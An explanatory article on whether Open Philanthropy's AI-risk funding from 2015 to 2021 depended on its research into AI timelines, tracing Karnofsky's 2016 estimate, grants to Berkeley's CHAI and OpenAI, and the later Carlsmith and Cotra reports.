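# Did Open Philanthropy's AI funding depend on its research into AI timelines?

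## What was decided and what was published, 2015 to 2021

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as GiveWell Labs, a project within the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to the editor's note on Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for them. For example, Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended.

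Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and led Open Philanthropy for many years before leaving in April 2024. He wrote many of the documents that bear on its AI funding, and the person publishing these opinions about the future of AI was also one of the two who signed off the grants. In 2016 a grant counted as "recommended" only once he and Tuna had approved it, as he noted in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*.

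The most important of those opinions concerned what he called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave a more detailed definition, which a technology could meet in any of three ways:

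- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

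The term is mostly looser than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", since a system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities.

AI timelines are estimates of when AI of a given level of capability will arrive. Open Philanthropy's staff published several long reports on them in 2020 and 2021, including Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). By then the organisation had been funding work on AI risk for five years. Whether the funding depended on research into timelines is partly a question of which funding decision and which research one means.

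### The sequence of events

Nearly all of the record comes from the funder's own pages. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was its early study of the cause, and its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explained the AI grant it made that summer. In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out why the cause would be a major priority. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* made the case for that year's largest AI grant, and Open Philanthropy (2017) did the same for the grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* introduced the research function behind the later reports. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* gives the years of those reports.

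| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2015 | Co-funding of the Future of Life Institute's research grants | $1,186,000, on top of about $6 million from Elon Musk (GiveWell) |
| August 2015 | Cause report on AI risk | A "shallow overview" to help set research priorities (GiveWell) |
| May 2016 | Announcement of AI risk as a major priority | A larger bet than other focus areas, mainly of senior staff time (Karnofsky) |
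| August 2016 | Grant to launch Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years (Open Philanthropy) |
| March 2017 | Grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit | $30 million over three years, with a board seat for Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy) |
| 2019 | Plan to build a "worldview investigations" function | Research on debatable views behind the choice of causes (Karnofsky) |
| September 2020 | Carlsmith's report | The computing power needed to match a human brain (Carlsmith) |
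| September 2020 | Cotra's draft report | A forecast of transformative AI from "biological anchors" (Cotra) |
| 2021 | Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* | A forecast from the history of other technologies (Open Philanthropy) |
| 2021 | Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* | Whether AI could raise growth about tenfold by 2100 (Open Philanthropy) |

David Roodman's report on long-run economic growth dates from the same period. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed it separately from the work on the likelihood of transformative AI, and it is discussed little below.

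The first two lines of the table show how publication dates can mislead. The cause report came out in August 2015, too late to be the study that led to the grant. Around May, the funder had told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just held a conference on AI risk, that it planned to recommend at least $1 million, and it settled the final sum around a review meeting in late June. The investigation behind the report may well have preceded the grant, with publication following later. Such delays were normal at the time. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) repeated an earlier admission that its public writing was running well behind its private investigations.

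The cause report was a shallow overview, a kind of report GiveWell worked on for a fixed time, and GiveWell warned readers that it had not vetted this one to its usual standard. The report's concerns were that an advanced AI agent might pursue a badly specified goal, and that governments or others might use AI as a weapon or for social control. GiveWell also looked for serious arguments against preparing for these risks and found the ones it met largely unconvincing. The report said little about timing. It cited surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines doing most human professions within 10 to 40 years, and cautioned that confident forecasts were "difficult or impossible".

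GiveWell concluded that extreme uncertainty, combined with plausible risks and very large stakes, favoured preparation. This argument needs some belief about timelines, since there would have been little reason to make a grant in 2015 if advanced AI were certain to be centuries away. But it was enough to believe that advanced AI might plausibly arrive this century.

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the cause "highly important and worthy of investment" but ranked biosecurity first, partly because it did not know what gaps Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute would leave. It also thought the field had too little work for a full-time staff member. By September it thought there was enough, because interest and the number of projects were growing. GiveWell reported that it had raised the cause's priority and hired a contractor to study the field in more depth.

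### What the 2016 announcement committed

In the spring of 2016, Open Philanthropy made a much larger commitment to AI risk, in senior staff time rather than grants. Karnofsky considered that time scarcer than money, and wrote that in this sense Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on its other focus areas, the causes in which it had decided to make grants regularly. Daniel Dewey would work on AI risk full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, both generalists, would give it significant time. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky accepted that this would leave less capacity for choosing causes and for other work across causes.

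Karnofsky set no funding target for AI, though the same plan had a target of at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. One reason was a shortage of "shovel-ready" opportunities, meaning grants that staff could investigate and recommend without much work. He thought it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy was recommending large amounts for AI. He and his colleagues planned to formally review their progress in about a year and reconsider how they were using senior staff.

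At the end of the year, Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy still found the cause highly promising and would keep staffing about the same. The work had not forced it to cut any other top priority. He said the organisation was better informed about the field, but he gave no new estimate of when transformative AI might arrive in his account of the AI programme.

Open Philanthropy's spending was in line with its modest financial promise. It recommended about $11 million in AI grants in 2016, half of it for Russell's centre. Although AI was the year's biggest bet, it received less than biosecurity (a little over $21 million), criminal justice reform (about $20 million) and farm animal welfare (about $15 million).

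AI grants rose to about $40 million in 2017, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*. OpenAI received $30 million. Without that grant, the programme would have spent roughly what it had the year before. The large financial commitment therefore came ten months after the announcement, through a single grant that Open Philanthropy had not promised in it.

### Four decisions

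"The commitment to AI" thus covers at least four decisions, and a belief about timelines could matter a great deal to one and not at all to another.

The most basic decision was whether to enter the field. GiveWell said that AI risk became a priority cause in March 2015. A month later it wrote that in March it "hadn't determined how to prioritize this cause". The two statements are consistent if the first is about entering the field and the second is about how high the cause ranked.

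Karnofsky decided both whether to make AI a focus area and how highly to rank it, and he treated these as separate decisions. He wrote that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but Open Philanthropy would not have prioritised it as highly. By his account, timelines affected AI's ranking but not its selection as a focus area.

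A cause's rank does not determine how fast to spend on it, as the 2016 figures show. The pace could also change once the programme was running. During 2018 Open Philanthropy chose to hold more money in reserve instead of expanding its budgets, while it sought more confidence about how to choose between causes. Karnofsky expected to avoid major growth in total giving in 2019.

The last decision is which particular grants to make. Two funders could enter the same field, rank it equally and spend the same amount each year, yet choose different grants. A funder who expects transformative AI in 60 years has good reason to build a university centre that trains researchers slowly, while one who expects it in ten may prefer to work with a company already at the frontier. Open Philanthropy did both within a year, so we can't tell from its overall record which expectation guided its choices.

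### Two bodies of timeline research

The earlier body of timeline research dates from 2015 and 2016. It consisted of the short passage in the cause report, Luke Muehlhauser's review of expert surveys and past forecasts, and a great deal of conversation, much of it with three AI researchers who were friends of Karnofsky's. Karnofsky wrote that he had put a fair amount of time into the question over the preceding year. He concluded that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He conceded that this judgement rested on a large number of undocumented conversations, and he did not expect his post to convince sceptics.

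The later research consists of reports by Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. They came out of the worldview investigations function, which Beckstead initially led and which was meant to be a major priority for newly hired research analysts. Its purpose was to identify debatable views that played a key part in the choice of causes, examine the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. One example Karnofsky gave was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial likelihood of arriving by 2036, which is the 2016 judgement with its 20-year period stated as an end date.

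The work went more slowly than Karnofsky had hoped. He later recounted that the team began with several questions about AI risk, but dropped all except the one about timelines after seeing how long each would take. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reported three write-ups in progress and none finished.

The two bodies of research therefore overlap heavily in subject but differ in how far anyone else could check them. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) said he had consulted more than 30 experts, and Cotra released her quantitative model with her draft. However, a published report was not an official position. Cotra asked readers not to spread her conclusions widely in condensed form because they did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

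The reports could also have affected colleagues before publication. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) dated most of her work to between about May 2019 and July 2020, with an internal review before she posted the draft in September. Her work could therefore have influenced grantmaking some months before it was published, but not in 2016 or 2017, before she had started.

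### Precedence and dependence

Russell's centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), announced its grant on 29 August 2016, four years before Carlsmith and Cotra published their reports, so the reports cannot have caused that grant. But the order of events does not show that the funding was independent of the reports.

But the grant was for five years, so Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to renew it. It did so in January 2021, four months after the first reports appeared. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), the new grant was for $11,955,246 over a further five years. That is more than double the earlier annual rate. If Cotra had found that transformative AI was almost certainly more than a century away, Open Philanthropy could have reduced the renewal or refused it.

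A decision depends on a belief if it would have been different without that belief. The 2016 grant could not have depended on the later reports, because it predates them. The 2021 renewal came late enough to have depended on them, but that doesn't show that it did. In its short entry, Good Ventures attributed the increase to the centre's plans to expand its research and student training, and did not mention timelines.

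Even when the research came first, the order of events doesn't show that the decision depended on it. Karnofsky may have formed his 10% judgement before he decided to make AI a major priority, and still have made that decision for other reasons. The order is also hard to establish from the documents, because he published the estimate after a year of looking into the question in private, in a post of 6 May 2016 that opened with the plan to prioritise AI.

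## The view that the reports confirmed a decision already made

Open Philanthropy had formed a view of AI timelines, built a programme and made its largest early AI grant before its researchers set out the reasons at length in the 2020–2021 reports. On a simple reading of these dates, the reports were confirmation, meaning research that supports an earlier decision and leaves it unchanged.

No one seems to have argued this case as a whole. Most of the evidence for it comes from Karnofsky's plans and annual reviews, though he never drew that conclusion. More comes from Cotra's account of her own report and from replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky himself argued for a quite different view, that Open Philanthropy's timelines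 were too long and that these mistaken beliefs controlled its funding.

### A view already held

When Carlsmith and Cotra published their reports in September 2020, AI had been a major priority for Open Philanthropy for over four years and the OpenAI grant was three and a half years old. In May 2016, Karnofsky had written that he was fairly, though not highly, confident that a "maximally thorough investigation" would put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. The later reports were the closest Open Philanthropy came to such an investigation, so its leader had already said what he expected from them and had acted on it.

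The wording of the plans for 2019 also fits this reading. Karnofsky described the subject of worldview investigations as "debatable views we hold", meaning views Open Philanthropy already had. His example was his own 2016 judgement about timelines, on which he had already based AI's high priority. He did not start from an open question, such as when transformative AI will arrive, and let the answer determine the choice of causes.

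Karnofsky wanted the team's write-ups to invite outside criticism and to make Open Philanthropy's own views more precise. He hoped to have fairly thorough write-ups of one or two key beliefs by 2020, though not necessarily ready for publication. A funder could want all of this without intending to change its spending.

A year later Open Philanthropy reported that the work had been "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions cut across many fields, so analysts had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any, get a lot of feedback from specialists, and keep deciding which sub-questions deserved thorough treatment. The closest the team had come to a finished public investigation was a report on moral patienthood, the question of which beings matter morally for their own sake. The team had kept only one AI question, whether there was "a strong case for reasonable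 likelihood" of transformative AI within a couple of decades. The answer could have been no, but the phrasing leans towards the existing view, since researchers with no prior position would more naturally have asked how likely it was.

Cotra said in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a podcast interview from early 2021, that she had expected her report to be a fairly simple evaluation of arguments made by Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, but that it grew as complications came up. She traced her approach to two of those advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who in 2015 and 2016 were working out how to improve on older forecasts based on the brain's computing power. Amodei was also one of the three friends whose opinions had informed Karnofsky's 2016 judgement. The report was therefore not a fully independent test of that judgement,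 because Amodei had helped to shape both.

She also said that much of the report was "framed as addressing a sceptical academic audience". She wanted to convince these readers that it was reasonable to expect a substantial chance of extremely capable AI soon. By the time she published, some of them had already changed their minds because of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and were telling her that her timelines were too long. Carlsmith's report was partly an input to hers, and she said she relied on it heavily for her estimate of the brain's computing power.

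A commenter who had worked at Russell's centre, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees, told Yudkowsky that the funder published such reports to advance discussion. Research can advance discussion and persuade academics without affecting any grants. But the reports could also have had other purposes, and in the same interview Cotra gave one that concerned the budget.

### Grants that did not wait for a forecast

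In his 2016 plan Karnofsky tried to choose work that would be useful even if he was wrong about timing. One of his principles was to support work that could help in a variety of scenarios, "rather than trying to make precise predictions". He didn't think anyone could be certain when transformative AI would arrive, what form it would take or what it would do. So one of his main goals was to get more people, especially technically trained people, thinking about the risks. He thought this could matter later even if the early research did not.

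The grants he had in mind included academic centres, workshops, fellowships and policy analysis. A fellowship that trains a doctoral student in AI safety could be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 15 years or in 40, so moving the best guess by a decade would barely change the case for funding it. Karnofsky had also come to believe there was a lot of technical work worth doing "regardless of how long it will be until the development of transformative AI".

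This is probably the best argument that the reports could have changed little. But work that doesn't need a precise date may still need a rough one, as the 2015 case for preparation did. The fellowship would achieve little if transformative AI were two years away. In the same post, Karnofsky gave the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as one of two reasons he no longer expected early technical work to be obsolete by the time it was needed. His preference for robust work made a more exact forecast less valuable, but he still relied on the rough one he already had.

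The commenter from Russell's centre also thought that Open Philanthropy's beliefs about timelines had made little difference to its grants for technical research, because people almost always want to act on the shorter timelines. An early grant could matter a lot if transformative AI arrives soon, when few people will have worked on its risks, but less if it arrives late, because others will have had decades to do the work. Two funders could therefore disagree by 15 years about the most likely date and still pay for the same research.

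Another commenter recalled that many of Open Philanthropy's staff had reasoned this way, and had the impression that most of the AI safety funding had been aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years. Both commenters were recalling events several years later. The second concluded that the possibility of short timelines had mattered a great deal. But if both are right, a report that moved the median estimate could have left the technical grants unchanged.

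Open Philanthropy also kept making AI grants while its researchers were writing their reports. Its largest AI recommendation for 2018 was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In 2019 it continued its support for Yudkowsky's institute and for Ought, a nonprofit research lab, and welcomed a second class of AI fellows. Its 2020 grants included several for research on adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Each year Karnofsky listed AI among the areas where he expected grantmaking to continue, without making this conditional on the researchers' findings.

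Steady grantmaking during the research is weaker evidence for confirmation than it looks, because one would expect it whether or not the research mattered. A funder that takes a question seriously would not normally suspend its grants for two years while studying it, since its grantees would have to lay people off. Growth in grantmaking is more informative, and Open Philanthropy was holding growth back until it was surer how to choose between causes. In his plans for 2019, Karnofsky called worldview investigations and the evaluation of past grants "key inputs" into that choice.

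A year later, Open Philanthropy called the worldview investigations "crucial" to two decisions it still had to make. One was how to divide its money between "long-termist" giving, which aims to improve civilisation's long-run prospects, and "near-termist" giving. The other was how to choose among long-termist causes, including AI risk.

Cotra's account agrees with this. She told 80,000 Hours that in 2018 and early 2019 Open Philanthropy hoped to expand towards its peak level of giving, and wanted to know which worldviews and focus areas should receive most of the increase. It wanted to rely less on deference and on Karnofsky's earlier conversations. Timelines seemed the most urgent of the empirical questions "that could impact where the budget went". She said this after publishing, when she had some reason to present her work as useful, but Karnofsky had written much the same before the results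 were known. Their accounts are the strongest evidence against the confirmation view, because both described a budget that Open Philanthropy had not yet settled.

Someone defending the view could answer that Open Philanthropy was already leaning toward long-termist work. Early in 2018, Karnofsky tentatively expected to recommend large allocations to it. Before any of the reports came out, Open Philanthropy had also said it was "reasonably likely" to recommend that more than half of its available capital go to such giving. The reports may therefore have only confirmed an existing plan. However, both statements were tentative, and neither specified how much would go to AI.

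### What a different answer would have changed

The order of events settles the question only for the decisions of 2016 and 2017. For later decisions, it matters whether different findings would have changed what Open Philanthropy did. If they would have, the research was a real check on its existing view, even if it ended up supporting that view. Otherwise, the research only confirmed a decision already made.

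Open Philanthropy said little about what would happen if its view turned out to be wrong. In the plans for 2019, Karnofsky wrote that he would count it as "a major benefit" if the work changed his colleagues' minds, or the minds of people who disagreed with them. This committed him to being open to a different belief, but he did not name a probability below which Open Philanthropy would cut AI funding, or say which grants would end. The review a year later quoted the same passage and added nothing about consequences.

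Karnofsky came closest to such a statement in 2016, when he said that AI would have ranked lower without his judgement about the next 20 years. If we take him at his word, a negative finding would not have closed the programme, but AI could have lost some senior staff time and perhaps, later, some of the new money. He did not say how much money, and he did not repeat the point as a rule when he set up the research team.

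The research could at least have produced a negative finding. In 2016 Karnofsky had listed several results that would have lowered his estimate. For example, he would have thought quite differently if trends had clearly shown that computers with the raw processing power of a human brain were still several decades away. Carlsmith later studied how much computing power that is, and a far higher figure would have suggested that such computers were further off. Cotra's own estimate for 2036 fell during her project and ended below the best guesses of a number of her colleagues, though it stayed above Karnofsky's 10%.

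Yudkowsky doubted that her method could have surprised anyone. In an essay quoted in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he suggested that it had enough adjustable parameters to produce the forecast of about 30 years that people in the field always make. Karnofsky answered that he knew several people who had reached medians of 15 years or less from their own interpretations of the same analysis. This is a fair reply to the charge that the method leads everyone to one number. It also means that readers who started with different views could draw different conclusions from the report, which makes it a weaker test of those views.

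In the same reply, Karnofsky called biological anchors "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines. That excludes whatever he believed on the word of people he trusted, which had been a large part of his case in 2016. A 2025 reply to Yudkowsky, evidently by Karnofsky, adds that his view of timelines in November 2021 had been broadly the same "for several years before that too". Cotra's report may therefore have become his main argument for a belief that it hardly changed. But "several years" could mean only since 2019, when she was already at work and may have been influencing him.

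Karnofsky did not report that the research had changed a grant or a budget. In his review of 2020, he described the finished reports as relevant to "future funding priorities" but named no decision that they had altered. He was more specific in the same review about a model two of his colleagues had built of how fast to spend money on near-termist causes, writing that it had informed the decision to give $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. This contrast is some evidence that the AI reports confirmed a decision already made, though they had been out for only a few months and concerned a division of capital that could take years to settle.

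## The view that a timeline judgement was an input from the start

On this view, Open Philanthropy's AI funding depended on research into timelines even if the reports of 2020 and 2021 changed nothing. The relevant research was the inquiry of 2015 and 2016, which ended in Karnofsky's judgement that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The best evidence for this view is Karnofsky's 2016 account of what he would have done without that judgement.

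### The estimate

Karnofsky called his 10% figure "moderately robust" and was much surer of the 1%. Both figures are minimums, and he did not give a median timeline. He thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away. Someone could therefore have shared his judgement while expecting the technology to arrive late in the century or after it.

He chose 20 years because he considered that an urgent timescale for a philanthropist. In his view, philanthropy had often taken a very long time to produce results, especially when it supported the gradual growth of organisations and fields. A funder who wanted a mature field of AI safety research by 2036 would have had to start early.

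### Surveys, hardware and past forecasts

Karnofsky began his explanation with expert surveys and hardware trends because he thought many readers would expect these to be the most useful evidence. He gave much more weight to conversations with his technical advisers. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Open Philanthropy hired in 2015, reviewed the surveys and trends in a short study that he published that October and revised the following spring (Muehlhauser 2015). He did not search the literature, because he had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011 and felt he knew where the best work was.

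Muehlhauser thought only one survey had avoided the main problems with choosing participants. In it, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent gave the years by which they thought it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist.

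| Chance that it exists | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The survey's median and mean dates for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence both fell within 20 years of 2016. Karnofsky also thought high-level machine intelligence was mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI, which would make the survey more favourable to his estimate. But he had major reservations about the survey. He believed the respondents were answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. People who take part in such surveys might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early. They might also be extrapolating from past progress without allowing for the new money and researchers entering the field, which would make their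 dates too late.

The hardware forecasts start from an estimate of how much computation a human brain does and extrapolate to the year when a computer that powerful will be affordable. Some of the estimates Muehlhauser collected implied that such hardware was already available for about $3 an hour, while the latest date was 2087. He gave the method very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the harder part. He found it interesting that these forecasts agreed with the surveys, but suspected that the best-known hardware forecasts had influenced the experts' answers.

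Muehlhauser thought people knew "very little" about timelines. His own 70% confidence interval for high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years, and he said that if he forgot this answer and someone asked him again, he might just as easily say 15 to 90 years, or 10 to 150. Karnofsky's 10% is compatible with Muehlhauser's interval but doesn't follow from it, and Karnofsky agreed that the surveys and trends would not justify his view on their own.

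Muehlhauser also studied past forecasts, to see whether AI's history of hype should make people discount new predictions. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s seemed to be mainly about narrow commercial programs. Karnofsky concluded that AI researchers' record gave little reason to discount their views, beyond allowing for the enthusiasm one would expect from people in any field.

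Muehlhauser asked what he would have believed about AI in the 1950s and 1960s. He thought he might well have accepted the hype if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists such as Marvin Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. By 2016 Karnofsky had spent far more than 40 hours on the subject, but he too had relied mostly on a few researchers in the field. Karnofsky acknowledged a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts.

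### The conversations about open problems

Karnofsky discussed timelines most with his advisers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all early in their careers. In 2015 Amodei was a research scientist at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, a Chinese technology company, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford.

Their discussions centred on how many separate advances transformative AI would need. If reading scientific papers, designing experiments and writing up results each required a fundamentally different algorithm, progress would come through a very large number of specialised insights, and AI that could do all the work of a scientist would probably be a long way off. But a few general methods might work across most intellectual tasks, and then a handful of breakthroughs could be enough. Karnofsky thought that what people knew about AI and the brain was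 compatible with either possibility.

Karnofsky saw some evidence for general methods in recent progress in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. The best team's error rate on a standard image recognition test had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Researchers had used the same broad approach for speech recognition, Atari games and the board game Go. He considered it a "live possibility" that deep learning, with perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would lead to transformative AI.

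To examine that possibility, the advisers began listing "core open problems", important kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Open Philanthropy invited them to a meeting at its offices with three other early-career researchers, and the six then refined the list together.

Karnofsky reported that there did not seem to be especially many problems, though he thought it highly possible that the group had missed many. Several problems might share a solution, and further work on deep learning might solve many of them. A few, such as learning without labelled examples, could be hard enough to slow the whole field dramatically, but none clearly required decades of trial and error. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps, some certain to be slow.

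The 10% figure, however, came from the participants' subjective estimates, since a list of problems does not yield a probability. Together, those estimates pointed to at least a 10% chance within 20 years. The lack of a known obstacle is also only modest evidence, because the hardest problems may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

### What would have lowered the estimate

Karnofsky said he could have given a much lower probability if the core problems had looked more numerous and varied, or if the advisers working on them had given lower odds. He said expert surveys with a much later date for a 10% chance would also have made him think quite differently, as would the hardware trends discussed earlier.

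The inquiry could therefore have counted against AI funding, which was necessary for it to be an input. But the two findings he considered most important both depended on the same small group. If its members were too optimistic about deep learning, they would probably have listed too few problems and estimated too high a probability.

He thought it would take at least 6 to 12 months of further investigation or new information to bring his estimate below 10%, so he expected the judgement to hold for much of the year before the planned review of senior staffing.

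Karnofsky also answered the charge that his argument was a "Pascal's Mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. He had rejected such arguments from others before, including about AI, and he still did not accept that being unable to prove a probability very low was a reason to think it reasonably high. He considered his own case different because Open Philanthropy had investigated the question from essentially every available angle, and because its findings could have led him to a lower probability.

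He added that 10% was large enough for him to tell apart from smaller probabilities. For example, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. This is a good answer to the objection that he was acting on a tiny probability, but it doesn't show that 10% was accurate.

### What Karnofsky would have done without it

Karnofsky wrote twice that AI would still have been a focus area without his timeline judgement, but a lower-ranked one. In the post arguing for AI as a cause, he supposed a "negligible probability" of transformative AI within 20 years. In the post explaining his timeline estimate, he supposed only that he did not hold his view, and wrote that AI would "probably" still be a focus area.

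The difference in wording matters because someone who put the chance at, say, 4% would have disagreed with Karnofsky without calling the chance negligible. Karnofsky did not say at what point between zero and 10% AI would have dropped in the ranking. He wrote that the stakes were high enough to more than make up for a 10% chance of the work being relevant within 20 years, and similar reasoning might well still hold at 4%. The ranking probably depended on the chance being large enough to take seriously, not on the exact figure.

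Open Philanthropy's statements when it entered the field are consistent with his claim that the decision to enter did not depend on the 20-year judgement. In March 2015 it placed AI in a second tier of risks that could cause massive disruption to civilisation "in the next century", and gave no estimate of when advanced AI might arrive. It said that a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and the open letter that followed, had convinced it that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and useful research to do.

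Open Philanthropy later wrote that it had started funding this work partly because it thought AI "had the potential to be transformative". That belief is mainly about what AI could do, and a funder with much longer timelines than Karnofsky's could hold it too.

Karnofsky's statements apply directly only to the ranking, but Open Philanthropy reported that AI had already risen by September 2015. Muehlhauser's review came out the next month, although colleagues may have seen his work earlier. Karnofsky said that AI's further rise in 2016 depended on the timeline judgement.

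Karnofsky said the shortage of grants ready to make had made him hesitate, but AI rose that far because he decided the case for it was compelling enough to outweigh this. If the case had been weaker, that hesitation might have kept AI lower on the list, which makes his claim about the ranking more believable.

Neither statement mentions the pace of spending. There is an indirect connection, because Karnofsky expected senior staff time to speed up the search for grants considerably and doubted that one specialist could do the work alone in the first year. If AI had ranked lower, Daniel Dewey might have had less help and the grants might have come more slowly. But this doesn't show how much of the later spending depended on Karnofsky's estimate.

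His statements leave the choice of particular grants open too, and he considered much of the technical research worth doing on any timeline.

### How he changed his mind

Karnofsky had been a prominent sceptic of work on AI risk, so his reasons for changing his mind give another way to judge how much timelines mattered. In September 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarised those reasons, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gave them in full. He thought such an account appropriate because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few people, including him, great weight in choosing causes and grants.

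He first met the arguments about AI risk in 2007. He already accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible, that it could transform society, and that it would not necessarily share human values. The lack of support from people with relevant expertise held him back. He took this as a sign that they had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. In 2012 he published a long criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main organisation then working on the problem. One of his arguments was that advanced AI might work as a tool that gives people information, rather than as an agent that pursues goals.

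The most important change between 2012 and 2015 was in how Karnofsky explained the experts' silence. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and got the impression that their colleagues had mostly not thought about the risks. He expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that AI far more capable than people could escape human control. But the book received a lot of positive attention, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he saw unpersuasive. The Future of Life Institute's conference convinced him that the strong objections he had imagined did not exist.

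By early 2015 he believed the risk was real, mainly because of the arguments and how experts responded to them. He was still unsure how much the new attention and Musk's gift had left for Open Philanthropy to do.

Karnofsky first mentions timelines at this point, writing that over the course of 2015 he "significantly changed my mind about how soon we should expect transformative AI". In the same period, Open Philanthropy investigated the institute's grant programme and hired Dewey to survey the field. Karnofsky said that these developments together made the cause still more appealing, but not how much each contributed. He wrote several pages about AI but only one sentence about the change in timelines. The change came late, but just before the decision to make AI a major priority, and that timing is consistent with his statements about the ranking.

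Tractability, meaning whether funding could achieve anything useful, probably mattered about as much in that last step. In May, Karnofsky had said that it had long been his biggest reservation, since he already considered the cause important and neglected. Shorter timelines reduced that reservation, but so did his conversations about technical problems that researchers could work on immediately.

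He had also become less pessimistic about speculative projects in general. He used to think that people rarely achieved much without trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. After reading about the history of science and philanthropy, he saw more hope for work based mainly on reasoning about the distant future. He thought past futurists had been accurate often enough to make long-term forecasting worth attempting, and hoped to publish more about this. Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, did not provide the support Karnofsky had hoped for, reporting that it was difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises, partly because many forecasts were too vague to score.

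Karnofsky's trust in particular people is harder to separate from timelines. He had come to respect the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, partly because its members had taken AI risk seriously before others did. He said he had become more inclined to think its arguments were well reasoned. He had also met his three main advisers through GiveWell and that community. His trust in these people therefore helped to produce the timeline judgement and is not a rival explanation for what he did.

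### Friends, sceptics and the echo chamber

Because the conversations were undocumented, outsiders could not check the part of the argument that mattered most. Karnofsky thought readers could verify his account of the surveys and hardware trends. But he did not expect them to reach his view of the core open problems unless they became experts or built their own close relationships with technical advisers. He had not published the list of problems, and said it was up to the researchers whether to publish it.

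Open Philanthropy published notes, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), on two discussions that Karnofsky held with the three advisers in March and April of that year. The topics it listed were research areas, applications, problems in the field and neglected goals, with no mention of when transformative AI might arrive. The notes show that the conversations were serious and began early, but a reader can't reconstruct the 10% figure from them.

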